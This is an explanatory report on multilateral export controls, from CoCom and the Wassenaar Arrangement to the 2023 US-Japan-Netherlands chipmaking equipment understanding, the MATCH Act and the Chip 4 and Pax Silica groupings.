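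CoCom had no power to punish violators. According to an American government paper from September 1987, which the CIA later declassified (CIA 1987), Japan and Norway had lacked sufficient legal sanctions but had since strengthened their laws. The Christian Science Monitor attributes Japan's prosecution of the companies to heavy American pressure and public exposure. Access to the American market thus gave Washington a means of enforcement that CoCom's rules did not provide.

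Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Some of these machines also helped make submarine propellers. It is therefore hard to say how much damage the Toshiba sale did. American officials gave conflicting accounts of whether Soviet propellers had become quieter before or after it, and Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had similar French equipment.

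The National Academies' panel had found wider differences in enforcement before the scandal broke. Few members checked buyers in other Western countries, who could re-export the goods to the East. The United States tried to compensate by requiring foreign firms to seek its permission before re-exporting American products. Allied governments resented this as a sign of mistrust, and many firms ignored it. The panel concluded that American controls, applied from a distance, were unlikely to stop suspicious sales that the host government had failed to stop.

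### Did the embargo slow the Soviet Union?

Nobody has a reliable measure of CoCom's effect, partly because the members kept so much secret. The National Academies' panel judged CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect" after the members tightened their controls in the early 1980s. The panel was assessing the system of controls and did not measure how much it had weakened Soviet forces.

When OTA asked in 1979 whether things would be different without CoCom, the general answer in Europe and Japan was "yes, but not much". Governments said they would have controlled weapons anyway, and the Soviet Union had few exports to pay for more Western equipment. The people who gave this answer wanted to trade, so they may have understated CoCom's effect. Others argued that the Soviet Union owed most of its technological breakthroughs to the West and would have been a stronger military opponent without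 the embargo.

The best-documented test of a Western embargo took place outside CoCom. In 1962 the United States wanted to stop allies from selling the large steel pipe that the Soviet Union needed for an oil pipeline to Eastern Europe. It proposed the embargo in NATO because Britain would have blocked it in CoCom. West Germany cancelled its contracts, but Britain ignored NATO's decision. The embargo delayed the pipeline by about a year and encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its own pipe industry.

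Computers may have been easier to withhold, because fewer countries made advanced ones and the technology improved faster. According to Gong, the CIA estimated in 1975 that Chinese computers were only about as effective as American ones from ten years earlier. The controls probably contributed to that gap, but so did China's political upheavals. The evidence that embargoes made technology slower and more expensive to acquire is stronger than the evidence that they kept a determined state from acquiring it altogether.

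Controls also became harder to maintain as the technology spread. An American assessment from the early 1980s, declassified by the CIA, attributed earlier relaxations to growing Soviet production, members' appetite for trade and new suppliers outside CoCom. The members still stayed together while they saw the Soviet Union as a military threat. In May 1990, after communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe, the United States proposed changes to CoCom's lists and administration. The Soviet Union dissolved the following year, leaving CoCom without its main target. China could not easily have replaced it, because members had never agreed for long on how strictly to treat China. The members closed CoCom on 31 March 1994 but kept many of its controls in national law until the Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996.

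## The Wassenaar Arrangement: broad membership and the consensus rule

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom in 1996 as the main forum in which governments agree on export controls for conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Its membership is much broader than CoCom's. Russia was a founding member, although CoCom had mainly targeted the Soviet Union, and the 42 participating states now also include India, Mexico, South Africa, Turkey and Ukraine. They agree on which goods need an export licence, but each decides alone whether to approve a particular sale. Since 2022 Russia has reportedly used the consensus rule to block controls on quantum computers and advanced chips, and the United States and its allies have responded by adopting matching controls in their own laws.

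### A common list without a common embargo

*Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-proliferation organisation NTI, dates the arrangement to a declaration issued in The Hague on 19 December 1995. The 33 founders adopted its main rules the following July. CoCom named its targets, but the arrangement's *Initial Elements* (1996) gives the more general purpose of preventing "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use technology.

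Members apply export controls to everything on two common lists, one for munitions and one for dual-use goods. They also exchange information, including regular reports on their arms transfers and on certain dual-use sales to non-members that they have approved or refused. These commitments are political rather than legal, as the Stockholm research institute SIPRI explains, and each government carries them out through its own laws.

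Unlike CoCom, the Wassenaar Arrangement gives members no veto over one another's sales. A government that refuses a sale can inform the others, but they don't have to refuse it too. If another member approves essentially the same sale of a sensitive dual-use item within three years of the refusal, it only has to notify the rest.

This freedom helps explain how such a varied group could form. Russia, a major arms exporter, could join the same group as the United States and other Western governments without either side needing the other's approval for its sales.

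### Who gets in

The published criteria include whether a country produces or exports arms or related dual-use goods, and whether it withholds them from countries whose behaviour causes concern. A candidate should also support the main non-proliferation treaties and regimes and have fully effective export controls. Any country that meets the criteria may apply, but admission is by consensus. Members have no right to buy from one another, although a good record may count in a member's favour when others consider exporting to it. The arrangement has no observer status for countries awaiting admission. It holds regular discussions with 45 non-members, according to the *General Debate Statement* that the head of its secretariat gave to a conference on the arms trade (Molnár, 2026).

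Russia's arms sales to Iran were the main obstacle to Russia joining as a founding member. In June 1995 Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin signed an understanding that Russia would make no new arms contracts with Iran and would complete existing ones by the end of 1999. The United States then supported Russia's entry. When Russia withdrew from the understanding in late 2000, it was already a full member with a veto, so the United States could no longer use admission as leverage.

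China has not joined, as the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* points out. This leaves a very large manufacturer outside the common controls, but if China joined, it would have the same veto as Russia. Members deliberate in confidence, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far China has stayed out by choice and how far existing members would have refused it.

India's admission in December 2017 shows that the criteria are flexible. The WTO describes them as factors that members take into account. India had never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the treaties the criteria mention, and according to SIPRI it did not join the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials, until January 2018. However, it had rewritten its national control list earlier in 2017 to cover Wassenaar's munitions and dual-use items.

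Membership gave India a vote on the lists, and an Indian ambassador chaired the Wassenaar Arrangement's plenary in 2023. Membership also helped India obtain technology, although the rules do not provide for this. In 2018 the United States moved India into its most favourable licensing group for many dual-use goods, citing India's membership of three of the four main export-control regimes. India remains outside the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, where China, a member, has opposed its entry.

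Turkey, which does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus, has probably kept it out of the arrangement over a dispute that has little to do with export controls. According to a US embassy cable published by Scoop, a Turkish official told an American adviser in December 2004 that Turkey would probably not change its position on Cyprus's application without new information about how Cyprus's entry would benefit the arrangement. He argued that members should judge applicants on what they could contribute, not on their membership of unrelated organisations such as the EU. The embassy noted that European governments were pressing Turkey to drop its opposition.

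The other 26 EU members all now belong to the arrangement. The European Commission's *Türkiye report 2025* (2025) accuses Turkey of continuing to obstruct Cyprus's accession to several "organisations and arrangements". It does not name Wassenaar, so the evidence that Turkey is still blocking Cyprus there is indirect. The exclusion does little practical harm to the arrangement, because EU law applies the Wassenaar lists in Cyprus too. However, Cyprus has no vote and no access to the information members share with one another.

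Russia has blocked Montenegro's entry, according to The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control*, which also quotes a military analyst as saying that Serbia was waiting to join. Members "reviewed the progress" of pending applications in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), which does not name the applicants or announce any admission. India is still the most recent country to join.

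### Russia's veto since 2022

According to the Elcano Royal Institute, most members consider Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a fellow member, a breach of Wassenaar's principles. They have no practical way to expel Russia, because expulsion would require consensus, including Russia's consent. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) reports that in January 2024 American and EU officials discussed excluding Russia or continuing without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". Russia was still on the list of participating states in December 2025.

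Because the talks are confidential, it is also hard to know exactly which proposals Russia has blocked. The European Commission (2025) attributed the small number of recent decisions in the regimes to Russia's behaviour since the invasion. The best guide to what was blocked is the set of controls the EU later adopted without Russia. According to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025), these included controls on quantum technology, equipment for making and testing semiconductors, and advanced computing chips.

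Russia has a motive to block additions to Wassenaar's control lists, because they would usually widen the EU's embargo against it. EU sanctions prohibit sales to Russia of everything on the EU's dual-use list, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), and most changes to that list follow decisions in Wassenaar and the other regimes.

Decisions are also slow because 42 governments have to agree and the plenary meets only once a year, so adding a new technology can take up to three years, according to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*.

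### Matching controls outside the arrangement

In 2024 several governments began putting controls that Wassenaar had not adopted into their own laws. France introduced controls on quantum technology on 2 February. CSIS reports that Japan said it wanted its similar measures to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement", and that Norway stressed that controls work only if as many countries as possible adopt the same ones. The United States had already reached an understanding on chipmaking equipment with Japan and the Netherlands in 2023. On 6 September 2024 it published its own rule, which covers quantum computers, advanced semiconductor technology and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing).

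The American rule also rewards countries that adopt matching controls. It requires a licence to export the listed items anywhere in the world, but exempts exports to countries with comparable controls, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items*. The exemption, called License Exception IEC (for "implemented export controls"), lets companies send the items to eligible countries, between those countries, and between users within them, as JD Supra's *BIS Implements New Controls on Additive Manufacturing, Quantum Computing, and Advanced Semiconductor* explains.

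The Commerce Department publishes a table of the eligible countries and items. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Qualms About Quantum*, describes the initial group as close Western European allies plus Australia and Japan. On 17 September 2024 the department added Denmark, Finland and Japan to the entries for certain items, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). Eligibility therefore depends on what a country controls, so an ally may qualify for one technology before another.

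Under this system, a country can gain easier access to American technology by changing its own law, without needing the approval of all 42 Wassenaar governments, including Russia's. But the United States alone judges whether the country's controls are equivalent, and it can reverse its decision. American law allowed similar access for countries outside CoCom in the 1980s, but few met the conditions. More countries qualified quickly in 2024, probably because the allies had coordinated their controls beforehand.

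Washington also reduced the effect on existing research through a separate general licence, which let companies keep sharing technology for one advanced type of transistor with partners in a wider group of friendly countries, provided the work had begun by 6 September 2024. Companies that use the licence must report to the US government annually.

The EU needed longer, because the Commission may update the common list only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted under international regimes or treaties. While Russia blocked new commitments, only some members introduced national controls. EU ministers agreed in May 2024 to look for a way to bring the blocked controls into EU law, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

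The EU extended its export controls beyond what the Wassenaar Arrangement as a whole had agreed, without changing the arrangement's rules. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the European Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these commitments as enough to amend the EU's control list, and adopted the new list on 8 September. The additions included quantum computers and chips with very high computing performance. They took effect in mid-November, after a period in which the European Parliament and the member states could object.

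A second set of additions took effect on 20 November 2026, according to the National Law Review. The 2025 list covered chips rated at 6,000 or more on a measure of peak computing power called Total Processing Performance. The new list also covers data-centre chips rated between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. It adds some of the equipment used with extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuit patterns. The EU now has its own procedure for extending controls when Russia objects, although it still needs its member states to agree.

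### Has broad membership emptied the arrangement?

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement can still agree on some changes to its control lists. The Arrangement reports that in 2025 they revised entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and ceramic composites, and removed some underwater lights and temperature sensors that no longer had military significance. The changes that the EU adopted from the export-control regimes in 2026 included higher thresholds for industrial lasers and batteries, so exporters need fewer licences. The EU list's new controls on data-centre chips came from outside the regimes. A government that mainly wants to limit a rival's computing power can therefore get little new help from Wassenaar.

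A comparison with the Australia Group suggests that one member with opposing aims can do more harm than a long membership list. The Australia Group has 43 members and, like Wassenaar, works by consensus, but Russia does not belong to it. Its members recently tightened controls on DNA synthesisers, lowering the threshold from chains of more than 1,500 bases to more than 500, and added controls on a chemical weapons precursor. Those controls may also be easier to agree on because they affect less trade than chip controls do.

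The case for Wassenaar's continued importance rests on the controls already in force. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, states that the two Wassenaar lists form the basis of the EU's dual-use and military lists. Non-members can use the Wassenaar lists too. Molnár calls them "a global standard" and "a public good". As head of the secretariat he would be expected to praise them, but their place in EU law supports his point. A company can apply much the same definition of a controlled laser or sensor in many countries because their governments agreed on it.

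SIPRI also finds that Wassenaar and the two other regimes to which Russia belongs could still function effectively and make small updates, even though they have difficulty agreeing on new list categories, chairs and statements. Wassenaar has recently done better than the Missile Technology Control Regime, which held no plenary in 2025 because its members could not agree on a chair. Wassenaar's members met in Vienna that December, issued a public statement and agreed that South Korea would take over as chair for 2026.

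It therefore seems that Wassenaar still maintains the established lists but can no longer be relied on to add the most contested technologies. Replacing it with a group that excluded Russia would put the established lists at risk, because other members might not join. Turkey, for example, has not adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia and, according to the European Commission, differs from the EU on certain export-control arrangements.

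Matching controls avoid that risk but may diverge, because each government can revise its own. The EU's 2026 update, for example, kept quantum computers on the list but dropped a general control on the technology for developing and producing them. The EU's partners would have to make the same change separately to stay aligned. The chair's statement from December 2025 does not mention reforming the consensus rule. Members are due to meet again in December 2026.

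## Chipmaking equipment: the 2023 understanding between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands

In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding to restrict sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China. A coalition of only three countries could deny China these machines because their companies made nearly all of them. The three governments still apply different rules, especially on repairing machines that Chinese factories already own. In 2026 members of the US Congress tried to end these differences with a bill, the MATCH Act, which the Dutch government is openly trying to stop.

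### Why three countries were enough

A chip factory builds circuits on a silicon wafer by repeatedly depositing a thin layer of material, printing a pattern on it with light (lithography), etching away the unwanted parts and checking the result. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, American companies were the only or dominant suppliers of several kinds of machine for depositing, etching and checking. In 2019, Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99% of the world market for steppers and scanners, the lithography machines that project the pattern onto the wafer. China's leading lithography company was more than 15 years behind them.

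The United States could therefore badly damage China's chip industry on its own, but perhaps not for long. Dutch and Japanese companies had mostly stayed out of the markets that American firms dominated, because catching up would have cost billions of dollars for little profit. If American firms left China, the Chinese market might make that investment worthwhile. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but that Dutch or Japanese help could restore its production in as little as a year or two. These estimates are one institute's judgement, but they explain why Washington wanted both governments to promise not to fill the gap.

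Three countries were enough to begin with, though other suppliers also mattered. Taiwan, which does much of the world's advanced chipmaking, had already said it would support the American rules. CSIS thought Germany, which makes key components for the machines, and South Korea, which has a small but sophisticated equipment industry, would need to join eventually.

### From American controls to an unpublished understanding

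On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. For logic chips, which do the computing, it set the limit at the 16-nanometre generation (smaller numbers mean more advanced chips). Chinese-owned factories could no longer expect a licence for the American machines needed to make chips at or beyond that limit. The United States consulted its allies but acted before they did, partly because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and partly to show that it would bear the costs it was asking others to accept.

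ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners. The Dutch government stopped licensing their export to China in 2019, after the Trump administration lobbied it to block a particular sale. The main dispute in 2022 was therefore about the next most advanced type, immersion scanners, which use deep ultraviolet light.

The talks ended in Washington on 27 January 2023 with no plan for a public announcement, according to Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023). Four days later Don Graves, the deputy commerce secretary, said "We can't talk about the deal right now" (Alper and Shepardson, *US official acknowledges Japan, Netherlands deal to curb chipmaking exports to China*, 2023). Some officials preferred to call it an "understanding", because they had not settled all the details. People who knew its contents told CSIS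 that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to restrict advanced lithography machines and to stop their companies from replacing the American equipment that China could no longer buy.

In March 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments said they would introduce new export controls. Neither named China or mentioned an agreement with the United States, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation, according to CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls*. Japan's controls on 23 items took effect in July, and the Dutch licensing rules followed in September.

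The informal arrangement also suited the Dutch government for legal reasons. The Wassenaar list covered EUV scanners but not immersion scanners, and Russia could block any addition. New EU-wide controls would have needed every member state's agreement. However, CSIS pointed to a provision of EU law that lets a single member state control unlisted goods if they might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The United States had stressed that advanced chips helped China design nuclear weapons and missiles, which CSIS suggested was partly meant to remind the Dutch government that it could act without a parliamentary vote.

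The first Dutch rules did not cover two older ASML immersion scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. Washington wanted these controlled too, and for a time it required American licences for them. In September 2024 the Netherlands extended its own controls to both and took over the licensing. Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece that opposes the bill, cites this as proof that negotiation works. But the Dutch changed their rules after Washington had already claimed the right to license Dutch machines, so the episode is equally good evidence that pressure works.

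### The exemption list of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 Washington used the foreign direct product rule to claim control over far more foreign equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created two rules. One covers certain advanced machines sent to China or any other country under an American arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of equipment for companies that the United States has designated for their part in advanced chipmaking.

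Both rules can apply to a machine made entirely abroad if it contains a chip made with American tools. Nearly every chip factory uses such tools, so the bureau told exporters to treat even one chip in a machine as a warning sign that the second rule might cover the machine.

The bureau then exempted exporters in 33 countries from most of these requirements. The list includes Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and every EU member except Cyprus and Malta. All four of the United States' Five Eyes partners are on it, although none was part of the 2023 understanding.

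| Where the exporter is | Advanced machines for any buyer in China | Wider range of equipment for designated companies |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 33 listed countries | Exempt | Generally exempt |
| Argentina, India or South Korea | American licence required, unless the country has equivalent controls | Licence required for one category, unless the country has equivalent controls |
| Israel, Malaysia, Singapore or Taiwan | American licence required, unless the country has equivalent controls | Licence required for most categories, but for only one if the exporter's parent company is based in a listed country |

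Chinese-owned exporters do not get the full exemption in any country. The parent company's location also matters in the last row, where a Dutch company's subsidiary in Singapore faces fewer restrictions than a Singaporean competitor.

The bureau said it chose the governments on the list because they belonged to multilateral export-control regimes such as Wassenaar and had the legal authority to control the most important equipment. It did not say that they had all used that authority. An unlisted country, by contrast, can avoid the first rule if it has comparable controls, meaning that it puts the same machines on its own control list and applies the same licensing policy as the United States.

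These grounds explain why Israel, Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan are missing, since none of them belongs to the regimes, but they do not fully explain the absence of South Korea, which is a member of Wassenaar. An earlier plan would have exempted South Korea along with Japan and the Netherlands, according to Reuters' *US exempts allies from new China chip equipment export rule* (2024). In March 2022 the Department of Commerce had exempted it from similar rules on exports to Russia after it promised to adopt matching controls. In December 2024 South Korea may have lacked the legal authority or not promised to use it, but the bureau did not explain individual omissions.

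Governments could also bargain for a place on the list. The Asia Group, a consultancy, expected Japan and the Netherlands to announce further controls of their own in exchange for their exemptions. Washington gave up little by exempting countries that make hardly any of this equipment. Japan and the Netherlands had much more to gain from an exemption, because it left their own governments in charge of licensing their most important exporters.

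### Servicing and the MATCH Act

An immersion scanner needs regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates. American toolmakers are barred from servicing equipment in China's advanced chip factories. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are still allowed to, even when their governments would no longer let them sell the same machine, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. In 2021, a US commission on artificial intelligence recommended that the three countries refuse by default to license exports of advanced lithography equipment to China. It expected this to limit Chinese firms' ability to repair their machines as well as replace them.

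American companies therefore lose business that their Dutch and Japanese competitors can keep. Senator Pete Ricketts, one of the MATCH Act's sponsors, argues that this "puts American companies last" in a statement in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. He also complains that Chinese buyers use front companies to get around restrictions on particular firms. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) describes another way around the restrictions, in which Chinese companies buy machines for older factories and then move them to advanced ones.

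Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026) reports that the Senate version would give Washington 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to persuade its allies to adopt comparable restrictions. If diplomacy failed and further delay would seriously harm American security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign companies itself. Servicing machines at designated Chinese factories would require an American licence, which the department would normally refuse.

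The bill would turn an occasional American tactic into a legal obligation with a deadline. It would also stop a president from relaxing the existing controls. This matters to its supporters because, according to ChinaTalk, the Trump administration has not substantively updated the chip controls since December 2024 and has considered weakening them.

The Netherlands objects mainly to losing control of its own export decisions. In November 2026 its government called the MATCH Act's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). A week later the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing, "Our focus is on making sure that the MATCH act will not be passed". The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological lead it was supposed to protect (The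 Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, has also voiced serious concerns, according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online (*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction*, 2026).

A lot of money is also at stake. China provided 29.1% of ASML's sales in 2025, and the company expects about 20% in 2026. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has estimated that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). That is around three-quarters of the revenue ASML expects from China, so the estimate may include lost sales of new machines.

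European critics also accuse the United States of inconsistency for wanting ASML to give up Chinese customers while letting Nvidia, an American company, sell some advanced AI chips to China. Two members of the European Parliament, Bart Groothuis and Bernd Lange, have warned that selective enforcement could damage European trust.

Supporters in Congress want to attach the bill to the annual defence legislation, which lawmakers had not finished in early December 2026. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

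### Have the controls worked?

China's most advanced factories still depend on foreign lithography. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses ASML scanners on its 7-nanometre production lines, and that no Chinese machine can replace them for volume production. The three governments therefore still control equipment China needs. But the controls have not stopped advanced production, since SMIC is making chips well below the 16-nanometre limit set in October 2022.

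Stockpiling is one reason. Chinese companies were already buying heavily before the first American rules, and they had another six to eight months to buy between the January 2023 understanding and the Japanese and Dutch controls. IO+ reports that the memory-chip makers CXMT and YMTC have stored enough ASML immersion and other deep ultraviolet machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore affect them slowly, but IO+ expects that if ASML stopped maintaining its machines, the share of usable chips in Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. If that is right, the servicing gap now matters more than the remaining differences over new machines.

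The Bureau of Industry and Security claimed in December 2024 that the earlier controls had been effective, but admitted in the same document that Chinese companies of concern were still buying foreign-made equipment that depended on American technology. The fall in China's share of ASML's sales is weak evidence either way, because it could reflect tighter controls, the earlier stockpiling or faster growth elsewhere.

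Dassen argues that tighter restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. His company, ASML, would lose sales under the bill, so he has an interest in saying this. But the argument is plausible, because a Chinese chipmaker that can still buy and repair ASML scanners has less reason to try an unproven domestic one. China was already trying to build its own equipment industry before 2022, however. It is uncertain how much faster Chinese toolmakers would improve under a stricter embargo, and whether that would outweigh the production China lost in the meantime.

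### Can a group built on chokepoints hold?

So far the understanding has held best for the most advanced machines. No member is known to have resumed EUV sales to China, and the Netherlands tightened its rules on immersion scanners in 2024. The understanding has held less well for servicing machines already in China, where Dutch and Japanese companies still do business and American companies have been forced out.

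The group is vulnerable to disagreements among its members. The 2023 understanding is about China alone, so a dispute over China policy affects its whole purpose, whereas CoCom's members could disagree about China because they agreed about the Soviet Union. The understanding also has no published text to settle what each government promised, and each government can interpret its own licensing rules.

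Control of a chokepoint also gives an unwilling member unusual power. If Britain had left CoCom, other countries could still have withheld many of the same goods, but no other country can supply ASML's scanners. Washington can threaten to license the scanners itself because they contain American technology. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* nevertheless doubts the assumption behind the MATCH Act that US law can bring allied export controls into line. Dutch officials would still have to help enforce rules they had opposed, and ASML would have a strong reason to design American technology out of its machines. Replacing that technology would be difficult while almost every chip factory uses American tools, but each American component ASML replaced would weaken Washington's future threats.

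Japan and the Netherlands were also American allies long before 2023, and both depend on the United States for their defence, so their cooperation does not show that a shared chokepoint would be enough to hold together a group that included a non-ally. Even between allies, a more durable arrangement would probably need an agreed rule on servicing and some way to share the cost of lost sales. The United States has offered exemptions from its own rules, which let Japan and the Netherlands keep control of their licensing but do not replace the income from China.

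## Chip 4 and Pax Silica: a stalled group of four and a fast-growing successor

Three countries could restrict chipmaking machines in 2023 because their companies made nearly all of them. Producing the chips takes more countries, and the United States has tried twice since 2022 to organise them. Its first proposal, Chip 4, would have linked the United States with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The four held video meetings in 2022 and 2023 but announced no agreement. The second, Pax Silica, began with seven signatories in December 2025 and had 25 by August 2026. Governments joined quickly, in part because they promised very little. By late 2026 the initiative had many plans but few finished projects.

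### Why Chip 4 had four members

The Biden administration proposed the group in March 2022, after a worldwide chip shortage had forced carmakers to halt production. Officials called it the US–East Asia Semiconductor Supply Chain Resilience Working Group. American companies led in chip design and design software, Japanese companies in materials and several kinds of equipment, and South Korean companies in memory chips. Taiwan made most of the world's advanced processors, largely for foreign customers. Together, the four covered nearly every step of production.

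The group's main gap was lithography, which depends on the Dutch company ASML. The four governments did not publish a reason for leaving the Netherlands out. They may have done so because the group, judging by its official name, was meant to keep East Asian factories supplying chips, while the Netherlands mainly supplies chipmaking machines. The United States was also negotiating separately with the Netherlands about what ASML could sell to China.

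South Korea was the most hesitant. Its newspapers reported in July 2022 that Washington wanted an answer by the end of August, and Seoul then agreed to attend a preliminary meeting without committing to join. Officials held that meeting by video on 28 September, and more senior officials met by video on 16 February 2023. Taiwan's foreign ministry said afterwards that they had discussed keeping the supply chain resilient and how they might cooperate in future. The four never announced a charter, a joint project or a common policy on exports.

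### Factories in China and a seat for Taiwan

South Korea had a lot to lose in China. In 2021 it exported about $128 billion worth of chips, about 39% of them to mainland China, or roughly 60% including Hong Kong. By industry estimates, Samsung made around 40% of its NAND flash, the memory used for storage, at its factory in Xi'an. SK Hynix made 40% to 50% of its DRAM, the working memory of computers, in Wuxi. These factories would be very hard to move, and they needed a steady supply of foreign machines.

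Seoul therefore worried less about talking to the other three than about what the talks might lead to. In August 2022 South Korean newspapers reported that the government wanted the group to respect the "one China" principle and avoid any mention of export restrictions. When the United States imposed its own restrictions that October, Samsung and SK Hynix obtained temporary permission to keep equipping their Chinese factories. South Korea had settled its most urgent problem with Washington rather than through the group.

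Companies from the four economies also competed with one another. Samsung competes with Taiwan's TSMC to make processors for other firms, and the American company Micron sells the same kinds of memory as Samsung and SK Hynix. Detailed information about inventories and orders would have helped the group foresee shortages, but it would also have helped rivals.

Taiwan's status limited what the group could become. None of the other three governments has diplomatic relations with Taiwan, and China objects to official contacts that treat it as a state. The American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy, convened the preliminary meeting. That arrangement is adequate for officials to exchange information by video call. A ministers' summit or a formal agreement would have been much harder to arrange, and South Korea would have risked Chinese retaliation for either.

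In August 2023 the leaders of the United States, Japan and South Korea met at Camp David and agreed to test an early-warning system for supply-chain disruptions, which was close to what Chip 4 had been meant to do. Leaving Taiwan out allowed the leaders to endorse the system in public, but it also excluded the place where a disruption would do the most damage to advanced chip production.

### The declaration of December 2025

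Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, started again with Pax Silica, a larger group with a broader subject. Its name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the compound from which manufacturers refine silicon. Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States signed the group's founding declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025.

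*The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), which Australia's Department of Industry reproduces in full, covers the whole supply chain for artificial intelligence, from minerals and energy to data centres and frontier models. The signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies", cooperate on investment security and respond to unfair trade practices. They do not mention China, although dependence on China is plainly the main concern.

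The commitments are weak even for a political declaration. The signatories "will endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of technological advances behind the AI economy. They also "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing "our respective policies" to protect technology, so each government keeps its own export controls. The text has no list of controlled goods, whereas Wassenaar's members at least agree to control the same items. It also has no minimum security standard, budget, or procedure for admitting or expelling members.

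### Who signed, and when

| Date | New signatories | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| 12 January 2026 | Qatar | 8 |
| 14 January 2026 | United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| 20 February 2026 | India | 10 |
| 17 March 2026 | Sweden | 11 |
| 16 April 2026 | Finland | 12 |
| 17 April 2026 | Philippines | 13 |
| 6 May 2026 | Norway | 14 |
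| Late June 2026 | European Union, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama and one other | 24 |
| 31 July 2026 | Italy | 25 |

Many published totals differ from these, often because they include governments that attended a meeting without signing. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates attended the December summit but did not sign the declaration, according to The Korea Times (2025), but the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* lists both as founders. Banjo (2026), in *US to announce Norway’s inclusion in Pax Silica group*, calls Norway the 15th country to join, probably because that count already included the Netherlands.

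The June figures are the hardest to reconcile. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine new parties, and Focus Taiwan (2026) attributes the same number to Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau. But the State Department's list had ten, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Accounts disagree about the tenth, and El Salvador, Paraguay and Portugal each appear in only some of them. Ten entries in June and Italy's in July bring the total to 25, the number ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) gives for August. The 25 are 24 countries and the EU, for which the European Commission signed.

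At the June summit, 35 governments added to the confusion by signing a second text, a statement on AI policy that Japan's Foreign Ministry published as the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. They support "pro-innovation" regulation, joint research and investment in data centres, and they plan to explore exporting AI technology together. They do not commit to withholding technology from anyone.

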